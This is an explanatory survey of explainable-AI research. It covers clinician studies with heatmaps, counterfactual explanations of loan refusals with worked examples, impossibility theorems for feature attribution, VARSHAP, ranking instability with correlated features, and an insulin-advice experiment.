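A doctor who sees a heatmap next to a diagnosis has only that patient's image and cannot group thousands of heatmaps or swap markers. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations would help clinicians notice a systematically biased model.

The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each worked through nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

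With a standard model and its explanations, the clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without any AI. With the biased model, it fell by 11.3 points. The explanations did not prevent this drop, according to Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary of the study. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations helped. The clinicians also worked from written cases, and might be more careful with real patients.

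*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated GradCAM explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy. That trust is not reassuring if the explanations do not help clinicians recognise a bad prediction.

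*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, and when they saw GradCAM heatmaps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read the images about 25% faster. But they had already assessed the same images without heatmaps, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again. The heatmaps also matched the radiologists' outlines of the tumours well, with an average overlap of 0.72, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a model relies on the wrong part of the image.

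## Counterfactual explanations of a refused loan

A counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant how much would have to change for the model to approve the loan, whereas a heatmap or a list of Shapley values shows only what contributed to the output. It compares the application with an alternative that a program has picked because the model approves it. The explanation therefore depends on how the program defines a small change and on which of many possible alternatives it returns.

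### The nearest input with the other outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, add two conditions to the basic idea of a counterfactual explanation. The variables that the explanation does not mention stay the same, and those it does mention ideally change as little as possible. A lender can give such an explanation without disclosing how its model works.

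The program looks for an input x′ that solves:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output, d is a distance, and λ sets how heavily a missed target counts. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It can use the same kind of optimiser that trains a neural network, but it adjusts the input and holds the weights fixed. The optimiser can get stuck at an input that is better than nearby inputs but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

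As a sensible first choice of distance, they suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, measures how widely people's values spread around the median. For incomes of 22, 30, 38, 46 and 70, the median is 38 and the distances from it are 16, 8, 0, 8 and 32, so the MAD is their median, 8. It would still be 8 if the highest income were 700. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

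Either change below would have got Nora her loan from the two-rule credit model. Suppose the spreads in the bank's data are 8 for income and 15 for savings.

| Change | Distance in raw units | Spread (MAD) | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 40 | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Savings from 5 to 20 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |

In raw units, the change in income is smaller, so the program reports that Nora would have got the loan with an income of 40. After scaling, the change in savings is smaller, so it reports that savings of 20 would have been enough. Both statements are true of the model, but each leaves out the other way to get the loan.

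Whether the change in income or the change in savings is nearer depends on whose data the bank uses to measure the spreads. If it used only refused applicants and their savings had a spread of 10, the scaled distance for savings would be 1.5, and income would be nearer again. Starting the optimiser from more random points would not settle which applicants to use as the reference. The spread between people also does not show how hard a change is for one person. Savings may vary a lot because some applicants have had 40 years longer to save.

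Wachter and colleagues show how much the distance can matter with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades (GPA) and their entrance exam score (LSAT). They asked what would have given each student an average predicted grade. These are the answers for one white student whose prediction was below average:

| Distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
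| The student's actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A GPA of 8.4 is impossible on the usual American scale, which ends at about 4. The unscaled distance favours it because GPAs vary much less than exam scores, so even an absurd change in GPA is numerically small.

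In the same example, the counterfactuals for the two Black students changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores, which shows that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change race, but this does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions. For the student in the table, changing race would probably have lowered the predicted grade further, which would explain why the search did not change it. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can reveal dependence on a protected attribute but cannot rule it out.

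### Lists of several counterfactuals

An obvious remedy for Nora is to show her both changes. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, present a program, DiCE, that searches for k counterfactuals at once by minimising:

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that do not get the desired outcome. It falls to zero once the output is safely past the decision threshold, because aiming for complete certainty would lead to larger changes than the applicant needs. The second term penalises distance from the applicant. The third rewards diversity through the determinant of a matrix K, whose entries are 1/(1 + the distance between two counterfactuals). For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical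 and approaches 1 as they move apart.

The next table applies this to three pairs of counterfactuals for Nora. It uses the scaled distances above and the weights that Mothilal and colleagues chose, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. The model approves every applicant in the table, so the first term is zero. A lower total is better.

| Pair (income, savings) | Average distance from Nora | Distance between the two | Diversity | Total |
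|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 20) and (30, 21) | 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| (30, 20) and (40, 5) | 1.13 | 2.25 | 0.91 | −0.34 |
| (30, 20) and (60, 5) | 2.38 | 4.75 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

The second pair is selected, so Nora learns about both limits. The first pair is closer to her but gives the same advice twice, while the third requires a much larger rise in income and adds hardly any diversity.

In tests on four datasets, with 500 people from each, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when the researchers requested ten. Methods without the diversity term returned more duplicates and failures as the number requested grew. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original cases, as expected from the trade-off.

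A longer list of counterfactuals gives the applicant a better chance of finding a change she can make. It can also show how the model decides similar cases. Mothilal and colleagues simulated a reader who gives each new case the same outcome as the nearest known example, either the original refusal or one of the approved counterfactuals. With at most ten counterfactuals, this simulated reader predicted the model's decisions on cases near the original about as accurately as LIME's linear models, which used 5,000 samples.

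No people took part in that test, and the simulated reader makes predictable mistakes. It places the limit for approval halfway between Nora and the counterfactual (40, 5), although the counterfactual lies right at the limit. An applicant with an income of 36 and savings of 5 is nearer to the counterfactual than to Nora, so the simulated reader predicts an approval, but the model refuses the loan. A reader also cannot tell from the list whether it is complete. If the bank also approved anyone with a guarantor, Nora's two counterfactuals would look the same.

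### Disagreement among generators

A company that wants to hide something can choose among true counterfactuals instead of falsifying one. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how much choice a company has. They applied 12 explanation methods to 200 cases from each of 40 datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each dataset, which produced 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods generate counterfactuals, and the other two are SHAP and Anchors, which finds if-then rules for a prediction.

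One case was a 26-year-old woman in a US census dataset whose predicted income was at most $50,000. Two versions of a generator called NICE changed only her capital gains, from $0 to $8,614. DiCE changed her capital gains and her age. SEDC changed her profile to that of a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who had never married and whose family role was "wife". One of the ten generators found no counterfactual.

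Brughmans and colleagues calculated the share of features missing from at least one of the available explanations for a case, to see how easily a company could hide a feature. For the random forests, the average was 99.6% across the ten counterfactual generators. A company that tried all ten could therefore nearly always find an explanation that left out race, sex or any other single feature.

The measure is high partly because counterfactuals change few features. The census data have 14 features, so an explanation that changes only capital gains leaves out 93% of them. A dataset with five features gives a better test, since an explanation that changes one feature leaves out only 80%. The measure was still 97.5% on that dataset. But leaving out a feature is misleading only if the model relied on it, and the measure does not take that into account.

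Brughmans and colleagues also found that a user could get a desired feature into the explanation by choosing the right generator. The disagreement between generators seemed to depend mainly on the dataset and the type of algorithm. They point out that having varied explanations can help when everyone has the same goal, as doctors and patients usually do. But a bank and a refused applicant have opposing interests, and the bank normally chooses the explanation.

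### Large weights that leave the decision unchanged

Using a feature attribution instead does not avoid the problem. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that attributions are poorly suited to explaining decisions, because a decision usually depends on whether a score passes a threshold.

In one of their examples, three features are all present (equal to 1), and a system acts if this score is at least 1:

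score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The score is 22, and the Shapley values of A₁, A₂ and A₃ are 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the largest value, but removing it never changes this decision, whichever other features are also removed. If only A₃ is removed, the score falls to 2, which is still enough for the same decision. Reversing the decision requires removing both A₁ and A₂.

SHAP can be applied to the decision itself, by giving one outcome the value 1 and the other 0. A₃ then gets zero, as it should, but we still cannot tell from the numbers how the features combine. Compared with the applicant at (50, 25), Nora's income and savings each account for half of her refusal. Suppose another bank requires both an income of 40 and savings of 20. It also refuses Nora, with the same attributions. Raising either income or savings to the other applicant's level would be enough at Nora's bank, but at the second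 bank she would need to raise both.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated lending system trained on Lending Club data. The system refused applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, only the loan amount and income could change, and changing either to its average value would have reversed the decision. SHAP assigned 0.5 to each. When the researchers lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, reversing the decision required both changes, but SHAP still assigned 0.5 to each.

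A feature can also affect a decision when its weight is zero. In another of their examples, adding A₃ raises the score if both other features are present, but lowers it by the same amount if only one is. These effects cancel out, so A₃ has a Shapley value of zero, even though removing it alone would reverse the decision. Something similar happened in a charity's mailing system that multiplied the predicted probability of a donation by its predicted size. For one household, the average size of past gifts appeared in all six counterfactual explanations, even though it had a negative SHAP value in the model for donation size. This comparison is less direct, because the SHAP value described one of the two models rather than the final decision.

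Counterfactuals do better here because they describe the decision directly. They show which changes are enough to reverse it and whether features have to change together, and they work the same way when a system combines several models. They can also be quicker to compute. In a system that chose Facebook users for an advert aimed at people over 50, Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran SHAP five times for a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. Only Paul McCartney's page ranked in the top three every time. Getting the same top three in every run took eight times as many samples and 21 seconds per run. Their counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found five pages. Removing the user's like from any one of them would have reversed the decision. The user's score was 42%, barely above the cut-off of 41.1%, so a small change was enough.

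Their search gives the same result on every run, but that result depends on a reference. The search replaces features with fixed values, such as the average, and looks for the smallest sets of replacements that reverse the decision. The approved applicants at Nora's bank have an average income of 42 and average savings of 13. Replacing her income with 42 gets her approved, but replacing her savings with 13 does not, because that average is below the savings limit. The search would therefore report income as the only explanation.

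The Lending Club data show a similar effect. One refused applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average loan, and reducing the amount to the average was enough for approval. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then replaced each value with the one expected for a similar approved applicant. The loan was only $123 above its expected value, but the applicant's income was $32,568 below the expected income, and low income was the only remaining explanation. The researchers consider comparison with the average suitable for a manager or an investor, and comparison with similar approved applicants more suitable for the refused applicant.

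### Implausible changes and retrained models

A counterfactual can be true of the model and still describe a change that nobody could make. DiCE's suggestions for a 22-year-old woman in the census data included being 65, married and male with a master's degree. Mothilal and colleagues let the user fix some features or limit their range, and they filter out combinations that break known causal rules, such as a higher degree at a younger age. Other generators favour alternatives that resemble real cases, but the applicant may still be unable to make the changes they suggest.

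Changing features separately also ignores their effects on one another. If Nora earns more, she will probably save more. Wachter and colleagues defend leaving out such links, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build. They also point out that a counterfactual can help someone find errors in her data. If the bank had recorded Nora's income as 30 when it was really 42, she would have reason to complain once she learned that 40 would have been enough. A clerk's mistake in one field need not affect the others, so treating the features as independent makes sense when looking for such errors.

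Advice also takes time to follow, and the model may change in the meantime. Mothilal and colleagues assume that it stays the same. Suppose Nora needs a year to raise her income to 40, and during that year the bank retrains its model on newer data, which moves the limit to 43. The bank refuses her again, even though the original explanation was correct. The nearest counterfactual is especially likely to fail in this way because it only just meets the original limit.

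*Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* proposes definitions that refer to groups of models instead of a single one. If three equally accurate models had income limits of 38, 40 and 43, an income of 40 would satisfy two of them and 43 would satisfy all three. Advising Nora to earn 43 would be safer, but she would have to earn 3 more than the current model requires. That advice would protect her only if the bank's next model resembled one of the three.

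### A test with career advisers

Researchers have proposed hundreds of counterfactual generators for recourse, the steps a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tests whether counterfactuals help people plan those steps better than simpler explanations do. It takes up a concern raised by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan that no algorithm can have data on everything that matters in a person's life. For example, childcare may prevent a parent from working more shifts, but she may be able to use less of her credit limit.

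Participants played career advisers to students whose internship applications an algorithm had refused. Each adviser read a refusal letter with an explanation, then chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, with the goal of getting the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The algorithm had no data on when the courses ran. In one condition the timetable suited the courses that the explanation pointed to, and in the other it made them a slow route to acceptance.

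| Experiment | Explanations compared | Acceptance on reapplying | Time to acceptance with the awkward timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual; reason codes | Similar | Later with the counterfactual |
| 2 | Feature attributions; reason codes | No significant improvement with attributions | No significant improvement with attributions |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals; reason codes | Higher with two counterfactuals | Later with two counterfactuals |

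Reason codes list the features that affected the decision most, but not how much each one has to change, so it is surprising that they led to about as many acceptances as a single counterfactual. In their written answers, most participants with counterfactuals said they had concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those with reason codes or attributions more often considered the time as well. A specific recommendation seems to have discouraged people from looking for a better option.

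Reason codes were also the least popular explanation in every experiment, so asking people which explanation they prefer may not identify the one that helps them most. However, the participants were planning for imaginary students and had no money or job of their own at stake. Upadhyay and colleagues see the result as a reason to consider other kinds of explanation, and to offer more than one counterfactual when developers use them.

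### Recourse or understanding

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals could help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that these aims can conflict. They describe a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan mainly because of his age. Two counterfactuals are true:

- If he were five to ten years younger, he would have received the loan.
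- If he had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year, he would have received the loan.

Only the second explanation gives the applicant something to do. The first tells him why the bank refused him and may give him grounds for a complaint.

Those who put recourse first, such as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, argue that people need to be able to plan their lives. Someone who is refused a loan can still pursue a home or a career if he knows how to reverse the decision, but he can't act on being told only that he is too old.

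Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that knowing which options are closed also helps people plan. They object that the advice about debt makes the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility. They compare the case to a fire that spread quickly because a landlord had used illegal, flammable materials. Perhaps the fire would not have spread if the tenants had installed fountains along the walls instead of keeping furniture and books there, but it would be absurd for the landlord to offer this as the explanation.

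They also compare the search for a convenient counterfactual to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They propose that developers register their method and assumptions in advance and keep to them, even when the result is unwelcome. This would limit the freedom that Brughmans and colleagues measured, although a company could still register a generator that it expects to make its model look good.

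One objection is that any true counterfactual provides some understanding. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept this, but they want explanations to identify the core reasons for a decision, and a remote counterfactual may reveal only a minor one. Another objection is that no true counterfactual is more "the reason" than any other. They answer that some factors matter more than others, but admit that counterfactual methods may be unable to identify them.

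That admission matters because Nora's case has no obvious core reason. Whether income or savings comes first depends on which distance measure and comparison applicants the bank chooses. The argument is stronger for the 65-year-old, where age weighed the most by stipulation, but in practice someone would have to establish that first.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh respond to the objection that people want advice they can use. They say a lender can give such advice, as long as it labels it as a recommendation and always gives the main reason for the refusal as well. This seems the better policy, and the experiments with career advisers support it somewhat, since people who were told only which features mattered sometimes made better plans than people who were given a specific target. The most useful answer for Nora would be the whole rule, that the bank requires an income of 40 or savings of 20.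 But Upadhyay and colleagues note that lenders resist disclosing this much because they regard their models as proprietary and worry that applicants will game them.

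## A theorem on what attributions say about other inputs

A refused applicant who learns that income had a large attribution may conclude that a higher income would have helped. That is a claim about inputs other than her own, and the attribution may not support it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues; preprint 2022, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* 2024) proves that a large class of attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing when used to judge such claims. The proof assumes exact attributions, so drawing more alternatives does not help.

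### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions for a case always add up to the model's output for that case minus a reference output. For integrated gradients, the reference is the model's output on the baseline. For SHAP, it is the model's average output over the background data.

Linearity concerns models that add up separate functions of each feature:

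f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

A linear method gives feature j the same attribution it would get if f_j were the whole model. If a credit model adds an income score to a savings score, for example, changing how it scores savings cannot affect the attribution of income.

Both properties sound desirable, but in a model of this kind they fully determine the attributions. The attribution of feature j must be f_j(x_j) minus the reference output of f_j. Many functions share these two values but can behave quite differently just above x_j.

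### Four models with one feature

Suppose a model has one input feature, and the background sample contains the values 1 to 5 equally often. The case to explain has the value 3. Each model's output changes linearly between the values in the table.

| Model | Outputs at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average output | SHAP attribution | Integrated gradients from 1 | Output at 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.62 |
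| B | 0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |

Models A and B have the same outputs except that the values at 2 and 4 are swapped. Their attributions at 3 are therefore equal, but a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. In model C, a small change has no effect, although the attribution is still 0.2. Model D responds to a small increase exactly as A does, but its attribution is zero.

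Bilodeau and colleagues treat questions like this as a test between two hypotheses, in this case that a small increase in the feature raises the output or that it lowers it. If someone sees an attribution of 0.2 and answers "it rises" with probability p, they are right about model A, where the output rises, with probability p, and about model B, where it falls, with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever p is, so a person who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would do just as well.

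The theorem extends this to any complete and linear method and any rule for interpreting its attributions:

worst-case sensitivity + worst-case specificity ≤ 1

In this example, sensitivity is the probability of recognising a rise and specificity is the probability of recognising a fall. Each is calculated for the model in the class on which the rule does worst.

Like the table, the general proof starts with two models that behave in opposite ways near the case, then adjusts their outputs further away until the attributions match. For a model with many features, one can build a pair of functions for each feature and add them up, because linearity ensures that the functions for other features do not change that feature's attribution. The class of models must include functions that bend in this way, a condition neural networks easily meet.

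Choosing a better reference population does not remove the problem. As long as some background rows lie outside the neighbourhood in question, changing the background sample would only change which pair of models shares an attribution.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

The theorem guarantees that a class of models contains pairs that an attribution cannot distinguish. It does not show that every trained model belongs to such a pair, or that attributions are useless for a narrower class.

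Linear models are one example. With a single feature of value x and weight w, the SHAP attribution is w × (x − average). If x is 4, the average is 3 and the attribution is 0.2, then w must be 0.2, so the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of the feature. Someone who knew that the model was linear could predict its response to any change, unless the case lies exactly at the average, where the attribution is zero whatever the weight.

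Similarly, a network trained on a large set of loan records may produce approval scores that rise steadily with income. A user who sees a positive attribution for an applicant with an above-average income would then be right to infer that more income raises the score. But the user would have to know about the steady rise from another source, because the attribution is also compatible with models like B.

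Bilodeau and colleagues add an average-case result to the worst-case theorem. But any average over models depends on how often each kind of model occurs, which a person looking at one explanation seldom knows. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets and conclude that the theorem's limits apply to neural networks trained on real data, not only to artificial functions. Eight datasets are not enough to establish how common these failures are among the models that companies use.

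The theorem does not cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient. At the value 3, the gradient is 0.2 for model A and −0.2 for model B, so it distinguishes the two. But it is reliable only for very small changes. Increasing the value from 3 to 5 lowers model A's output from 0.6 to 0, even though the gradient at 3 is positive.

### Running the model on the inputs in question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on the inputs that matter for it. In a poster about the work, they give two example tasks, which are finding out how income affects the predicted probability of a loan default and whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues carried out the watermark task when they pasted the copyright tag onto a picture of a car. For models A and B, a single run at 3.1 is enough.

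Questions about several features at once need more runs. Suppose the user wants to know whether any combination of changes within an allowed range would raise the output by a certain amount. A program can draw random combinations and run the model on each. If suitable values take up 40% of the range for each of k features, a random draw is suitable in all of them with probability 0.4ᵏ. The number of draws needed for a 90% chance of at least one success is:

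n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.4ᵏ)

| Features that may change | Draws for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 10 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | about 209 million |

The figure for ten features agrees with an example from Bilodeau and colleagues that needs roughly 20,000 queries. That is practical for a fast model, since Kernel SHAP with ten features and 100 background rows already runs the model on about 102,000 altered inputs. With 20 features, random draws would take too many queries, but few questions require changing every feature at once. If an applicant can change only her income and savings, 14 draws are enough under the same assumptions.

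The 40% figure is an assumption that depends on how quickly the output can change and on suitable values lying on both sides of the best one. If the best value is at the edge of the allowed range, only half as many values are suitable, and the number of draws rises from 5 to 11 for one feature and from 22,000 to about 22 million for ten. This need not matter for a feature such as income if the output is known to rise with it throughout the range, because the program can test the highest allowed value.

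This approach also requires unrestricted access to the model. A bank can run its own model as often as it likes, but an outside auditor may be limited to a few queries.

### VARSHAP and nearby copies

SHAP gives models A and C the same attribution because its average includes outputs for inputs far from the case. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) propose instead comparing the case with altered copies drawn from a normal distribution centred on it. Each feature's variance among the copies is α times its variance in the training data, so a smaller α keeps the copies closer to the case.

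VARSHAP then measures how much the model's output varies among the copies, and how much this variance falls when a feature is fixed at the case's own value. It averages these reductions over all coalitions of features, using the same weights as SHAP. In a linear model, the size of the attribution for a feature with coefficient w is w² times the feature's variance among the copies.

We can apply this to the four models above, using copies with a standard deviation of 0.1. Near the value 3, the slopes of models A, B, C and D are 0.2, −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the VARSHAP attributions are 0.0004 for A, B and D, and zero for C. They correctly show that the feature has no local effect in C and matters as much in D as in A. The SHAP attributions are wrong on both points if the user reads them as descriptions of local behaviour.

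But VARSHAP cannot distinguish A from B, because squaring removes the sign. This is by design, since Gajewski and colleagues derive the use of variance from several requirements, including that increases and decreases in the output count equally. The attributions add up to the variance among the copies rather than to a difference between outputs, so VARSHAP is not complete in the theorem's sense. It does not depend on the model's behaviour far from the input, but an applicant still would not learn from it whether to raise or lower a feature.

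Gajewski and colleagues demonstrated the dependence with simulated patients in three groups. In one dataset, the outcome for every patient was X₁ + 0.2X₂. In the other, the rule for the third group was changed to X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂. They explained the output for a patient at (0, 0), the centre of the first group, where the rule was the same in both datasets. SHAP gave X₂ a positive attribution in the first dataset and a negative one in the second, while VARSHAP and LIME gave much the same results in both. This happened both with trained networks and with models that applied the rules exactly, so training errors did not cause it.

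They call this an inherent flaw in SHAP, but it is a flaw only if the user wants to know about local behaviour, as with distant baselines in integrated gradients.

VARSHAP is not fully independent of the population either, because the spread of the copies depends on the training data. If a new group of patients doubled a feature's standard deviation, its attribution in a linear model would quadruple, even if the model stayed the same. The copies are also not always very local. Gajewski and colleagues tested scaling parameters of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and at 1.0 the copies are as widely spread as the training data.

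The tests covered handwritten digits, wine quality and measurements of Parkinson's patients, with three models for each dataset. VARSHAP had the best average rank over all the scores, at 3.39 with the two larger scaling parameters, against 3.74 for Kernel SHAP with real background data and 5.51 or worse for LIME. This lead came mostly from scores for conciseness and stability under small changes to the input. VARSHAP never ranked first on the six scores for faithfulness, which measure whether the highlighted features affect the output. Kernel SHAP led on the three computed by filling in random values, and LIME on the three computed by filling in black. The better overall rank is therefore weak evidence that VARSHAP describes models more accurately.

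### Near-duplicate features and retrained models

VARSHAP changes features independently, and Gajewski and colleagues leave correlated features for future work. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim that correlated features limit every method that ranks features. Their May 2026 preprint is the work of independent researchers and has not yet been peer reviewed.

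Caraker and colleagues consider collinear features, meaning features that are correlated with one another, such as two measurements of the same tumour. They rank features by their importance to the model as a whole, for example by average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model.
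- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, without ties.

In Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, completeness concerned the sum of the attributions. The term has an unrelated meaning here. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe that theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem shows what follows when a method has both.

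Their own proof is short. Suppose training can produce one model in which income has a larger attribution than savings, and another in which savings has the larger one. A complete ranking must put one first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is not faithful to the second. The argument holds whenever the attributions for two models put a pair of features in opposite orders, whether or not the features are correlated. Caraker and colleagues add an explanation of why collinear features produce such models.

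Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, with each new tree correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose two features carry almost the same information. Random details of training, such as which rows the program samples, decide which feature the first tree uses. That tree accounts for much of the information the two features share, so the other feature has less left to contribute. The feature used first then tends to appear in more of the later trees as well. Retraining the model with a different random seed may favor the other feature.

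Caraker and colleagues derive that, with a correlation of ρ and T trees, this process uses the leading feature about T/(2 − ρ²) times and the other about (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²) times. For ρ = 0.9 and 100 trees, that is about 84 and 16, a ratio of 5.3. In their simulations, the ratio at this correlation was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula greatly overstates the gap, although the direction of the effect does not depend on the formula.

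Other models divide the credit differently. Lasso tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. In a random forest, the trees are trained independently, so two equally useful features get similar attributions. The small difference between them can still change sign between runs.

If two features are completely interchangeable, each one ranks higher in half of the models, and two models trained with different seeds rank them in opposite orders half of the time. Caraker and colleagues measured a rate of 48% on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which Zhou and colleagues also used to test LIME. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Real features are rarely interchangeable, so most unstable pairs should reverse order less than half of the time.

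They also formalised the argument in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Doing so exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions and makes a logical error in the central proof unlikely. Lean cannot check whether the assumptions behind the numerical formulas describe real training.

Their remedy, DASH, trains many models with different seeds and averages the size of each feature's SHAP values over them. Interchangeable features then get nearly equal averages, and the user reports a tie. The next table shows the share of comparisons in which two correlated features swapped ranks, using simulated data with ten features.

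| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on one model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| SHAP with bootstrap resampling | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% |
| DASH with 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| SHAP, ranking only clearly separated pairs | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Resampling made no difference because it reduces the noise in explaining one model but doesn't affect the differences between models. The last method had the fewest changes partly because it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs and left the others tied.

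The number of models that DASH needs depends on how close the two features' attributions are. For a 5% chance of the wrong order, Caraker and colleagues put the number at 2.71 × σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average gap between the two attributions and σ is the standard deviation of the gap across models. If the gap is half its standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For the worst perimeter and worst area of the breast tumours, the gap was about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires about 120 models. With 25 models, this pair changed places in 29.8% of comparisons, although Caraker and colleagues say in their summary that the rate is below 1% with 25 or more models.

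A user who does not need to separate near-duplicate features could also add up their attributions. In the example with 100 trees, the two features together account for all 100 uses, whichever is used more.

DASH describes what a training procedure tends to produce, which helps a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease. Like RoSHAP, it is less suited to someone refused a loan, because that decision depended on one particular model. For questions about a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's SHAP values alongside the averages, with a warning that the model's values are unstable.

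## What people infer from two examples: the insulin experiment

After seeing a few explained decisions, people may think they know how a system will treat other cases. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions can be no help in predicting this, but their proof does not show what people conclude from explanations in practice. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating XAI* by giving people insulin advice with a rule, two examples or no explanation.

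### Advice from an invented system

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, and the right dose before a meal depends on circumstances such as exercise and alcohol. The researchers invented a system that advised a higher or lower dose than usual. The participants were healthy people who imagined having the disease, because patients vary in what they know about it and some have misconceptions.

Each situation listed three of nine factors. Of the nine, water, caffeine and mood had no effect on the advice, and the other six affected it once they passed a limit. In a second experiment, the system used some wrong limits, so its advice was sometimes incorrect.

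| Factor | Correct limit | Limit in the faulty system | Dose beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol | over 1 unit | over 1 unit | lower |
| Planned exercise | over 17 minutes | over 20 minutes | lower |
| Physical health | diarrhoea and nausea | diarrhoea and nausea | lower |
| Sleep | under 6 hours | under 6 hours | higher |
| Temperature | over 26 °C | over 31 °C | higher |
| Expected tension | over 3 (a little tense) | over 4 (quite tense) | higher |

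The first experiment had 45 participants, 15 in each of three groups. All of them first saw 18 situations with the system's advice for each. One group also saw a rule giving the value of the decisive factor at which the advice would have changed. Another group also saw two past situations as similar as possible to the current one, one where the same advice had been correct and one where the alternative advice had been correct. The control group saw no explanation. Everyone then read 30 new situations, predicted the system's advice and chose the factor they thought had decided it.

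The people who had seen rules were significantly better than the other two groups at naming the decisive factor. Those who had seen examples did no better than the control group. But neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the advice.

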